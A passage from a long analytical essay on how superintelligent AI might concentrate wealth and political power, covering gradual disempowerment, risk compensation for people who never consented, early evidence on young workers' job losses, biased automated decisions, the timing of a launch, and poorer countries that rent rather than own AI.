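Drago and Laine point out that money is a poor substitute for talent today, because the best people are scarce and hard to hire. Jeff Bezos was already a billionaire when he founded Blue Origin, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, but SpaceX came to dominate the launch business. Once AI can do the work, an investor could run thousands of copies of an AI as capable as the best engineer, and newcomers would have even less chance of overtaking people who already have capital.

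That would entrench the rich as a group. For one company or government to pull away from all the others, its AI would probably also have to speed up the development of better AI. Suppose two companies improve their AI at the same pace and one is six months ahead. If capabilities double every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If they double every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

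In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) points out that the most powerful person in the world today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. He thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) could change that, and people would then keep their civil liberties only if its controllers let them.

A lead in software doesn't give anyone control until it becomes a lead in weapons, factories or political influence, and the leader in this example has six months to turn one into the other. Factories take time to build, and rivals would notice them. Rivals can also copy the leader. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI was first to turn it into a hugely popular chatbot.

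*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that several AI companies might hold one another in a stalemate, or many smaller institutions might run open models. In that case nobody could assemble enough powerful allies to overthrow the government, just as nobody can today. Governments could also demand that AI systems obey the government over the companies that made them. This would protect citizens from a company but leave them more exposed to their own government.

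### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well, according to the paper, partly because they could not run without people. AI would gradually weaken that dependence. A company that lets AI set its prices and choose its suppliers may outcompete one that waits for managers to decide. A ministry that uses AI to assess claims and draft laws saves money, but years later its officials may no longer understand the system well enough to overrule it. Meanwhile, AI produces more of the news and entertainment that shape people's political views.

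Each loss can make the others worse. Companies that employ few people can still lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws may make it easier to replace more people. In the extreme case that Drago and Laine describe, much of the economy could run without human consumers. All of this could happen legally, so there may be no obvious moment to resist.

The argument assumes that handing decisions to AI remains advantageous, that those who refuse lose out to competitors, and that people cannot agree to stop. Sufficiently capable and loyal AI systems might warn their users, but a manager who heeded the warning would still lose customers to competitors who ignored it. A common rule that people must be able to review and reverse certain decisions would remove that disadvantage, at least among the countries that adopted it.

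Whether people should hand over such decisions became a public dispute in November 2026. Axios reported that AI executives were pushing back against the view, which it called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objected that nobody voted to build machines to replace people, and that building them is incompatible with democratic control. Amodei's good intentions would not resolve the worry about a gradual loss of control, because in that scenario nobody intends the result.

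### People who already live on transfers

The old and the disabled are the best evidence that people can do well without economic leverage. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that essentially every developed country makes large payments to groups whose labour earns little, and they suggest that the fear of lost leverage may be too fatalistic. They also explain how such payments could continue even if the recipients were useful to no one. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organise against him, because their taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay. Each of the others keeps paying because the rest would punish him too.

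Growth would also reduce the share of output needed to support everyone. If the economy were ten times as rich, with the same population, the government could pay everyone today's average income with a tenth of total output. A 10% tax would be too low to make a coup worthwhile, even in the example with cheap repression.

Pensioners are an imperfect comparison, though. They vote, most of them once worked, and nearly every taxpayer has parents and expects to grow old. People with lifelong disabilities are a closer comparison, but they are a minority, whereas almost everyone might depend on payments from a few owners after full automation. Trammell and Ho see why people might want a firmer guarantee. They rank schemes by how much control over capital each gives citizens, up to "kill switches" that would let people shut down machines much as workers now strike.

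### Whether law follows ownership

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that concentrated ownership does not automatically bring control of law and democracy. Property depends on courts and police, and in a democracy voters have a say in what those institutions enforce. Landowners dominated the British Parliament at the start of the nineteenth century, yet Parliament extended the vote three times before 1900 and introduced a new estate duty in 1894.

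*Liberalism Forever* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Karl Marx, who saw wages under pressure and capital accumulating, and predicted a crisis. Wages today are far higher than in his time, inequality is lower and more people share political power. The essay credits liberal institutions, which adapted in ways Marx did not foresee. But this happened while employers needed workers and generals needed soldiers, so it does not show what would happen if they no longer did.

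The rich can also use money to get particular laws passed without controlling the whole state. Frankel (2026), in *Oligarchy is a Symptom, Not the Cause*, disputes that inequality is the root cause of America's political troubles, but accepts that the very richest have kept their fortunes in the family by successfully pushing to have the estate tax nearly dismantled. If the rich could do that while most voters still had jobs, they might be able to gain political control without a coup once most voters don't.

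AI might strengthen voters too. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes a bad scenario, closer to the surveillance state in Orwell's *1984*. Krier has also considered that danger, writing with Justin Bullock and Samuel Hammond about a "Despotic Leviathan", a state that AI makes too powerful for its citizens to restrain.

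### Giving everyone a superintelligence

Meta proposes to prevent concentration by giving everyone access to AI. In the company's 2026 statement, *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg promises each person a capable agent that works for them around the clock, a tutor, and tools for starting a business. Billions of people would get free versions, and an auction would allocate extra compute to those willing to pay. Zuckerberg argues that because people disagree about what makes a good life, neither a superintelligence nor a small group of experts should decide it for them. He regards a balance of power as the basis of safety and says that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has not ended well in the past.

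Naam (2026) agrees in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*. He expects accidents and misuse in a world of many competing AIs, but he thinks societies with such competition have proved more resilient, and that anyone who wants a single dominant AI should have to give extremely strong evidence for it. Access to superintelligence could give people some leverage. A tenant with a superintelligent lawyer could fight an unlawful eviction, and a dismissed worker could start a company without raising money.

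Access gives people less power than control, however, because Meta would still own the data centres and could change or withdraw the free version. An auction gives the most compute to whoever can pay for it, so a billionaire could run far more agents than the tenant. Meta's plan would therefore spread power best if people already had similar amounts of money.

Dickens raises the further problems that liberal rights protect only those a society includes, and that spreading powerful AI makes catastrophes from competition more likely. He also distinguishes giving every person an AI from putting a democratic government in charge of one. Government control would keep dangerous systems in fewer hands, but citizens would have to trust the government.

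### Whether voters would turn against inequality

Voters might stop this process. *Inequality &lt;&gt; Democracy &lt;&gt; ASI* (frmsaul, 2026), a pseudonymous post dated 29 November, argues that liberal democracies rest on a bargain that most voters dislike. Voters accept low taxes on capital gains, weak estate taxes and light rules on trusts because they believe these policies produce growth that benefits them. In the United States, retirement accounts and mortgage subsidies make the bargain more acceptable to voters by giving many workers a stake in shares and houses.

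Superintelligence would end the bargain, because inequality would no longer contribute to growth once AI did all the work and decided where to invest. frmsaul expects voters to notice immediately and vote against inequality. A country could then keep only two of the three things in the title. The Astral Codex Ten post likewise suggests that voters who oppose wealth taxes today might feel less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats". *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that voters would be furious at missing out on a boom and might prevent it.

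The economic premise is plausible but not certain. Rich people save more of their income than others do, so taxing them could still slow growth unless the government invested the money. Voters may also be less angry than frmsaul expects if their own incomes are rising quickly, even while the owners' incomes rise much faster.

The larger difficulty is that voters may want to tax the owners but be unable to. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, voters want high taxes from the start, and those taxes make a coup attractive. Inequality and superintelligence without democracy is also one of the pairs that frmsaul's title allows. Voters would be in a much stronger position if they acted while the police and the army were still made up of people who could refuse an order.

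## Which groups would bear the harms

Almost everyone would lose something if a few owners gained political control, but other harms from superintelligence would fall much more heavily on some people than on others. A catastrophe could kill people who had no part in building the technology. So far, those losing work seem to be mostly young people looking for office jobs. Biased software can deprive someone of a job or send the police to the wrong street. Slowing AI down might reduce these harms, but some people are too old or too ill to wait for the medicine that superintelligence might bring.

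### Risks that people never agreed to take

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If superintelligence could wipe out humanity, she faces that risk along with the people who build it. They conclude that fairness entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

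They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle. When one person's activities put others at risk, policymakers should consider arranging compensation for the risk itself, even if the harm never happens. Ordinary law mostly requires compensation only for actual harm, so a driver who takes a corner too fast owes nothing to the pedestrians he narrowly misses. But compensating people afterwards fails if the victim is dead or if the damage exceeds what the culprit and insurers can cover, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

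The principle could do damage if governments applied it too strictly. A laboratory that tests a new vaccine puts some people at risk, but it also protects many who never pay it. If the laboratory had to pay for every risk and got nothing for those wider benefits, it might not develop the vaccine. Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging for only the harmful side effects of an activity could produce worse incentives than ignoring all its side effects.

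How much would the girl have to receive? Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cost her L, and she receives a benefit B only if it doesn't happen. On average she breaks even if

(1 − p)B = pL.

If superintelligence carries a 10% risk of killing someone, the gain from success has to be worth a ninth of what that person would lose by dying for them to break even. A girl who would otherwise live another 60 years, and who cared only about the number of years, would break even if success added about 6.7 years to her life. Monetary compensation might also be affordable. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year.

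People can break even on average without having agreed to the risk. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds, and offering the patient money afterwards does not change that. But no society could function if every risk needed everyone's consent. People who live under a flight path, for example, never agreed to the small chance that an aeroplane will fall on them.

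The legal scholar George Fletcher suggested in 1972 that it matters whether people impose similar risks on one another. Two pilots in the same sky endanger each other about equally, so neither has much of a complaint against the other. A pilot endangers the people below far more than they endanger him, so he should pay for the damage if he crashes into a house. The village girl is like the people on the ground, except that she could not move away from the risk, and could not sue after an extinction.

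Benefits to a girl in Azerbaijan would therefore answer only part of her complaint. Others would not simply be gaining at her expense, but nobody would have asked her whether she wanted to take the risk. A democratic government could ask its own voters, but she has no vote in the United States. No law or contract currently entitles her to compensation either.

### Who is losing work so far

Lost work is easier to measure than the risk of extinction. Many studies begin with exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or change. In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's agency for work, built an exposure index from nearly 30,000 job descriptions, using worker surveys, expert reviews and AI models (UN News, 2025). About one worker in four worldwide has an exposed job, with 34% in wealthy countries and 11% in low-income ones, where fewer people work in offices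 (Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs* summarises the figures).

Women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's. ITPro's *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI* reports that in high-income countries, the jobs at highest risk of automation make up 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's. An ILO brief from March 2026 found that about 29% of female-dominated occupations are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones (Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report*). According to HRD's *GenAI to hit women's jobs more than men's, ILO warns*, the ILO attributes the gap to women holding more of the jobs that AI can automate and fewer technical jobs, and to AI systems reproducing existing gender biases.

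Exposure to AI also varies by ethnicity and education. In 2023, Rakesh Kochhar of the Pew Research Center found that 24% of Asian workers and 20% of white workers in the United States were in the most exposed jobs, compared with 15% of Black workers and 13% of Hispanic workers. The share was 27% for workers with at least a bachelor's degree and 12% for those who had only finished high school.

We can't tell from exposure who will lose a job. The ILO's researchers expect AI to change most exposed jobs rather than eliminate them. An office clerk, for example, might spend less time typing and more time dealing with customers.

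Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for actual losses in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. From January 2021 to June 2026, they followed a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure and compared the top two fifths with the other three.

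After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

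Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Those harmed are therefore largely people who were never hired, and they do not appear in layoff counts. Employment declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as a helper. The average decline was steeper for young women than for young men because more young women work in the most exposed occupations. In occupations with few graduates, the employment gap extended to workers as old as 30, so experience may protect people without degrees less well.

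Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly do not claim to have shown that AI caused any of this. When they compared occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI shrank from 18% to 9%. The 9% figure is more accurate if young graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as pandemic disruption to their studies. But if AI is especially good at what universities teach, the adjustment hides part of its effect.

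The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and were already falling back before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But by then they had only returned to their 2018–2019 position, and they kept falling afterward, even when interest rates came down.

The ADP sample may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was about 13% in the payroll data but 2% in a large Census Bureau survey, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration.

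Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, similarly compared people aged 22 to 24 with people aged 35 to 44, using public records organised by industry and state. The younger group's employment in exposed industries, relative to other industries, fell by about 16% more than the older group's. In a household survey, the difference was about 12%, but it shrank to 2% when they weighted every occupation in every state equally.

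They then applied the same list of exposed industries to the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and the years just after. Young workers had fallen behind by 15% to 18% then too, long before generative AI. Employers in these industries may simply stop hiring young people whenever business is uncertain. But the earlier downturns also reduced older workers' employment in exposed industries, which does not seem to have happened this time.

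Studies of individual employers might settle whether AI is the cause, but they disagree. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted generative AI, and a Danish one that found no link between adoption and a decline in early careers. The evidence is fairly good that young Americans are finding it harder to get office jobs exposed to AI, but much weaker that AI is the main reason.

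### Unequal treatment by automated decisions

Software can also harm people by judging them unfairly. Employers who use AI to sort job applications often point out that a person makes the final decision. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this safeguard by asking 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. The résumés were of similar quality, but names and affinity-group memberships suggested that an applicant was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

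People who chose job candidates without AI, or with AI recommendations that showed no racial preference, picked candidates from each racial group at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The experiment controlled the recommendations, so differences between the candidates cannot explain the result. This suggests that a human reviewer may do little to correct biased hiring software, though the experiment does not show how often real software is this biased.

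Policing software can make an existing bias worse. If officers have recorded more drug offences in one district because they patrol it more, a program trained on those records will send them back there, and they will find more offences to record. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this in 2016 with police data from Oakland, California. The program would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimates of drug use were similar for both.

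Sometimes the bias is deliberate. In Xinjiang, Chinese police have used a data platform to pick out Uyghurs and other Muslims for investigation. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that the system could flag a person for using too much electricity.

Superintelligence might help reduce accidental unfairness. A system that could judge an applicant's work accurately would have less need to infer ability from a name, and one that could account for how uneven patrols skew police records could correct for it. But if police used superintelligence to find Uyghurs, it would make that surveillance more thorough.

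### If AI could do every job

The employment studies are a poor guide to the effects of full automation. They compare occupations, which is useful only while AI can do some jobs and not others. If AI and robots did all paid work, a secretary and a roofer would both have to live on what they owned and what their government paid them.

The ethnic groups with the most exposed jobs today could be harmed less than others if people lost their jobs and had to live on their wealth, because these groups have the most of it. According to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, the median Asian family in the United States had $536,000 in wealth in 2022 and the median white family had $285,000. Hispanic families had about $62,000 and Black families about $45,000. The young could do badly whether the harm depends on job exposure or on wealth. The median family headed by someone under 35 had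 $39,000, compared with about $410,000 for those aged 65 to 74.

Citizenship would also matter more, because governments tend to reserve their most generous payments for citizens. Gas has made Qatar's citizens rich, but they are about a tenth of its residents, and the migrants who do most of the work depend on wages. Altman's proposed fund would exclude foreign residents as well as workers abroad. A care worker who had lived in Texas for 15 years without citizenship would get nothing from it when she lost her job to a robot.

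Research on AI's social effects offers little direct evidence about who superintelligence would harm. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 768 studies of well-being, found in searches that ended in 2024. Of the studies on inequality, 57% were negative about AI's effects, as were 48% of those on employment. But over half of the well-being studies were conceptual, and so were 86% of those on existential risk. These percentages therefore mostly reflect researchers' concerns. Only 1% of the studies looked at harms from producing AI, such as insecure work for the people who prepare its training data, many of them in poorer countries.

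### How experts rank unfair distribution

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts gave "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" an average severity of 3.47 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). It ranked fourth, but the top three risks all scored 3.49, so the order among these four means very little.

The experts saw an 18% chance that this risk would have catastrophic results by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and an 11% chance with pragmatic safeguards. They expected safeguards to make a bigger difference to the race between AI developers, cutting the chance from 17% to 7%. One participant explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the concentration of power hard to reverse by technical means.

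The researchers also asked everyone to name the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 272 participants came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers could track responses from 826 invitees, and 163 of those invitees took part. Others volunteered or came through professional networks. In total, 214 participants completed all three rounds.

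The panelists study AI risks and may be more worried than other AI experts. Some put themselves forward, and they rated the severity of only the risks they knew best. They had no record of accurate forecasting. Because 79% came from Europe or North America, the panel had relatively few members from places where people might share the risks of AI without sharing the profits. The category is also so broad that someone who feared a dictatorship and someone who feared low wages could both have given it a high score.

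### Who would lose from a delay

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even if the dangers are serious, delaying superintelligence would also harm people. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find cures for the diseases that kill most of them, and perhaps for ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

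His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if

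(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk. In his more realistic models, safety research gradually reduces the danger, and people value an extra year less if they already expect to live for centuries. In many of these models, it is best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

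How long a person should want to wait for superintelligence depends on their age. Suppose launching it today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and ten more years of research would cut this to 5%, but a 20-year-old has a 99% chance of surviving those ten years and an 80-year-old has a 40% chance.

| Chance of living to see a successful launch | Launch today | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
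| 20-year-old | 80% | 94% |
| 80-year-old | 80% | 38% |

The 20-year-old should wait. The 80-year-old should not, and a younger person with a fatal illness would be in much the same position. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are hard, including the poor, have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from abundance. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their relative youth is not a reason for them to wait.

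Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this usually strengthens the case for an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would count for more. The main exception is the view he calls the "full cup", which holds that living far beyond about 70 adds little value. On that view the young have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could keep them from reaching 70.

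Bostrom rejects the idea that old people have already had enough life. He thinks old age seems less valuable mainly because people now spend it in pain or poor health, which medicine developed with superintelligence would cure. Even in poor health, many old people want to live longer. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of one remaining year they would trade for excellent health, over two thirds offered a month or less.

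Bostrom's calculations count only people who are already alive. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, and anyone who cares about them could accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that the life-years calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view.

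Age does not determine people's opinions either. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so he has less time to wait than a student, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

These differences matter because very few people may decide when to launch superintelligence. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that someone who cares mainly about their own survival should accept a larger risk than is rational for humanity as a whole. An ageing president or chief executive might take a risk that the girl in Azerbaijan, with most of her life ahead of her, would refuse.

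Bostrom's argument that launching superintelligence early would help the poor also depends on who would get the medical treatments it makes possible, a question he sets aside in his paper. If treatment costs more than an 80-year-old in a poor country or her government can pay, she will have run the same risk of extinction as everyone else and will still die of old age.

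## Countries that do not own the technology

Whether a government could afford a medical treatment would depend partly on how much AI had enriched its country. A country can use AI in every office and hospital without owning any of it. If it rents the technology from foreign companies, it gets the work that AI does, but the profits go to those companies, which can also withdraw the service.

### What a country loses by renting

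Suppose a law firm in Nairobi replaces a clerk who earns $6,000 a year with an AI subscription. If several companies sell equally good AI for $600 a year, the firm keeps most of the saving, and Kenya can tax it. If only one company sells an AI that can do the job, it can charge nearly $6,000, and almost the whole salary goes abroad. Kenya then loses the tax on that salary, and local shops lose what the clerk would have spent there.

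A government can try to tax what foreign companies sell to its residents, but the companies' home government may retaliate. Canada planned such a tax on large technology companies and dropped it in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Kenya has much less to bargain with than Canada, so it would probably find such pressure harder to resist.

Low wages might also stop attracting industry. South Korea and China began their long booms partly by making clothes and toys with cheap labour. Suppose sewing a shirt costs $1 in Dhaka and $8 in Ohio, and shipping it from Dhaka to an American shop costs another $1. The shirt from Dhaka is $6 cheaper. If a robot can sew it for 50 cents in either place, the shirt from Ohio is $1 cheaper because it avoids the shipping. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund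 working paper, cites earlier research in which better robots could shrink developing economies, especially if they replace unskilled workers. Robots still handle soft cloth badly, so office services may be at risk sooner, including the call centres and similar businesses that employ about 1.8 million people in the Philippines.

A foreign supplier can also cut off access. In July 2025, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%, Microsoft shut the company out of its email and documents. No Indian authority had asked for the cut-off. Microsoft restored the service about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. If a country's tax office and power grid ran on a foreign superintelligence, its government might give way in an unrelated dispute to keep them running.

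### If 80% of AI income goes abroad

Growiec and colleagues include foreign ownership in their model through two fractions. ζK is the share of a country's physical capital that foreigners own, and ζAI is the share of its AI that they own. Before taxes and government payments, the income that stays in the country is

(1 − ζK) × capital income + wages + (1 − ζAI) × AI income.

A hypothetical country has ten residents, who earn equal wages. It produces 100 a year before AI and 160 afterwards. Residents own all the physical capital throughout, so ζK is zero. One resident owns all of this capital and any AI that residents own.

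| | Before AI | With AI owned at home | With 80% of AI income going abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Wages | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Income from physical capital | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| AI income that residents keep | 0 | 70 | 14 |
| National income | 100 | 160 | 104 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

In the last column, output has risen by 60% but national income by only 4%. The country also looks more equal than it would if it owned its AI, because the missing income would have gone to the rich. Its workers earn exactly the same in both cases. Growiec and colleagues point out this effect, and in their model domestic inequality is the same whether the missing income goes to foreigners or to an AI outside human control.

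Foreign ownership matters much more to workers once the government tries to help them. Suppose it taxes residents' AI income at 25% and divides the money equally. If residents own all the AI, each resident receives 1.75. A worker's income is then 6.25, slightly more than the 6 she earned before AI. If 80% of the AI income goes abroad untaxed, each resident receives 0.35 and her income is only 4.85.

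Competition would help. If it halved the price of AI and local customers kept the savings, the payment abroad would fall from 56 to 28 and national income would be 132. But under full automation, income would eventually shift from software to chips and robots, so ζK would come to matter more than ζAI. A data centre outside Nairobi would not solve Kenya's problem if a Californian company owned it, because the profits would still go abroad.

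### Where the developers and computers are

Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. Computing capacity is at least as concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify and China had 15%. Their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, so these shares are uncertain. Researchers at Oxford found data centres specialised for AI in 32 countries in 2025.

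A few other places control something the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. This gives the Netherlands and Taiwan bargaining power that most poorer countries lack.

### What the UN and the IMF found

From about the 1970s, many poorer countries gradually caught up with richer ones. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) warned in December 2025 that AI could reverse this, because countries start with very different infrastructure, skills and computing power. But UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) also says that AI could add around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific.

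Cerutti and colleagues used a model of the world economy to estimate how the gains from AI would differ between countries. In the model, a country's gains depend on how many of its jobs AI can affect, how well its institutions and workers are prepared, and whether it can get the chips and data. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries, which therefore have fewer jobs at risk but also less to gain. Over ten years, AI raised American output in the model by 5.6% if productivity grew quickly and by 1.9% if it grew slowly. Advanced economies could gain twice as much as low-income countries, or more. When poorer countries' access to AI was restricted, the American gain was over three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation narrowed the gap but did not close it.

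The gap may be temporary. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), another IMF paper, advanced economies adopt AI early and immediately grow faster. Poorer economies adopt it later, and until then the rising cost of capital slows their growth. They eventually benefit too, but the divergence could last a long time.

These are model forecasts, and the optimistic ones vary enormously. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News, cites the World Bank's view that AI could bring a century's worth of development within a decade if countries fix their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. It also cites an IMF estimate that AI could make Sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger over the same period, or 0.4% a year. Cerutti and colleagues' model also doesn't explicitly include unemployment, so it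 cannot be used to estimate what would happen to the Philippines if call centres closed. All of these forecasts concern AI that makes existing economies more productive. Superintelligence could produce a far larger gap between countries, because a country's income would then depend mostly on what it owned.

### How quickly cheap AI spreads

People in poor countries have taken up AI unusually fast. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. The cost of using a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT also fell more than 280-fold in about two years, according to Stanford's AI Index.

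Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify a copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones on many tests. The Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) recommends such open models to poorer countries because adapting one is much cheaper than building one or paying licence fees. A foreign company also can't switch off a copy already running on a ministry's own machines.

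There is early evidence of benefits. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians who had an AI assistant to check their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without one. The study did not establish that patients recovered better.

Developing countries have 70% of AI users but more than 80% of the world's people. About one person in eight there uses AI, compared with more than one in four in rich countries. UNDP puts use at close to 5% in many low-income countries. Those who do use AI are also unrepresentative of the population. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used data on how people in different countries use Anthropic's models to build an index of how concentrated AI's benefits are across occupations. The index was close to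 1 in developing economies, where almost all the value arose among a small group of professionals, and averaged 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income ones. Data from a single American company may miss people who use cheaper Chinese models, so the true gap could be smaller.

Cheap AI and open weights therefore weaken the case that poorer countries will get nothing, but they do less to change who owns the chips. A superintelligence might also need far more computing power than a poor country has, and its developer might refuse to publish the weights for fear of misuse.

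### Why national payments stop at the border

Governments of countries that own the technology could tax AI profits heavily without sending any of the money abroad. National funds and basic incomes, like the fund Altman proposed, normally pay only citizens or residents. The clerk in Nairobi would get nothing, even if the money that once paid her salary had become part of those profits.

Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari for the view that full automation would require a basic income administered globally. Paying everyone on Earth $1 a day would cost about $3 trillion a year, which is under 3% of world output but roughly 14 times what rich governments gave in official aid in 2024. If AI made the world ten times richer, the same payment would be trivial, but voters in the countries that own the technology would still have to agree to it.

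### Benefit-sharing agreements

In a benefit-sharing agreement, the countries that own advanced AI would promise to share something with those that don't, such as money, the use of AI models, or the chips needed to run them. In return, the other countries would usually have to accept safety rules.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or acquire advanced AI. The Collaborative could give safe technology to states that agreed to stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty under which many states would join a moratorium on the most advanced AI research, and a small, vetted group would do that research for all of them. States with no chance of winning an AI race would gain some influence and a share in the benefits.

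A state that owns the technology might agree to share its benefits out of self-interest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes benefit sharing as an incentive for other states to join a treaty, and cites Claire Dennis and colleagues' suggestion that sharing could also help leading countries sell more AI abroad. If the United States feared a dangerous project in a country with cheap electricity and lax laws, it might pay that country to admit inspectors.

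A poorer state could therefore offer to stay out of the race and let others check that it has. The offer has value only if the state could plausibly host a dangerous project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, openly favors powerful states. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and other states might join if they had significant power or specific leverage over AI development.

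A treaty would bind the owner state in international law, but no court could force the United States or China to pay. Owner states could also make a vague promise about AI and keep it while giving very little. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a promise of this kind. States without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them, and countries able to help with peaceful nuclear technology agreed to do so, but the treaty does not specify how much help they must give.

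Promises to share can also fail when people need them most. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing Covid vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. India, where its main supplier was based, had halted exports for months to vaccinate its own population. A government facing mass unemployment might likewise keep its computing power for its own citizens. An agreement would be more credible if the state that owns the technology paid in advance, or placed chips in the other countries before they gave anything up.

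### Buying a share of the owner

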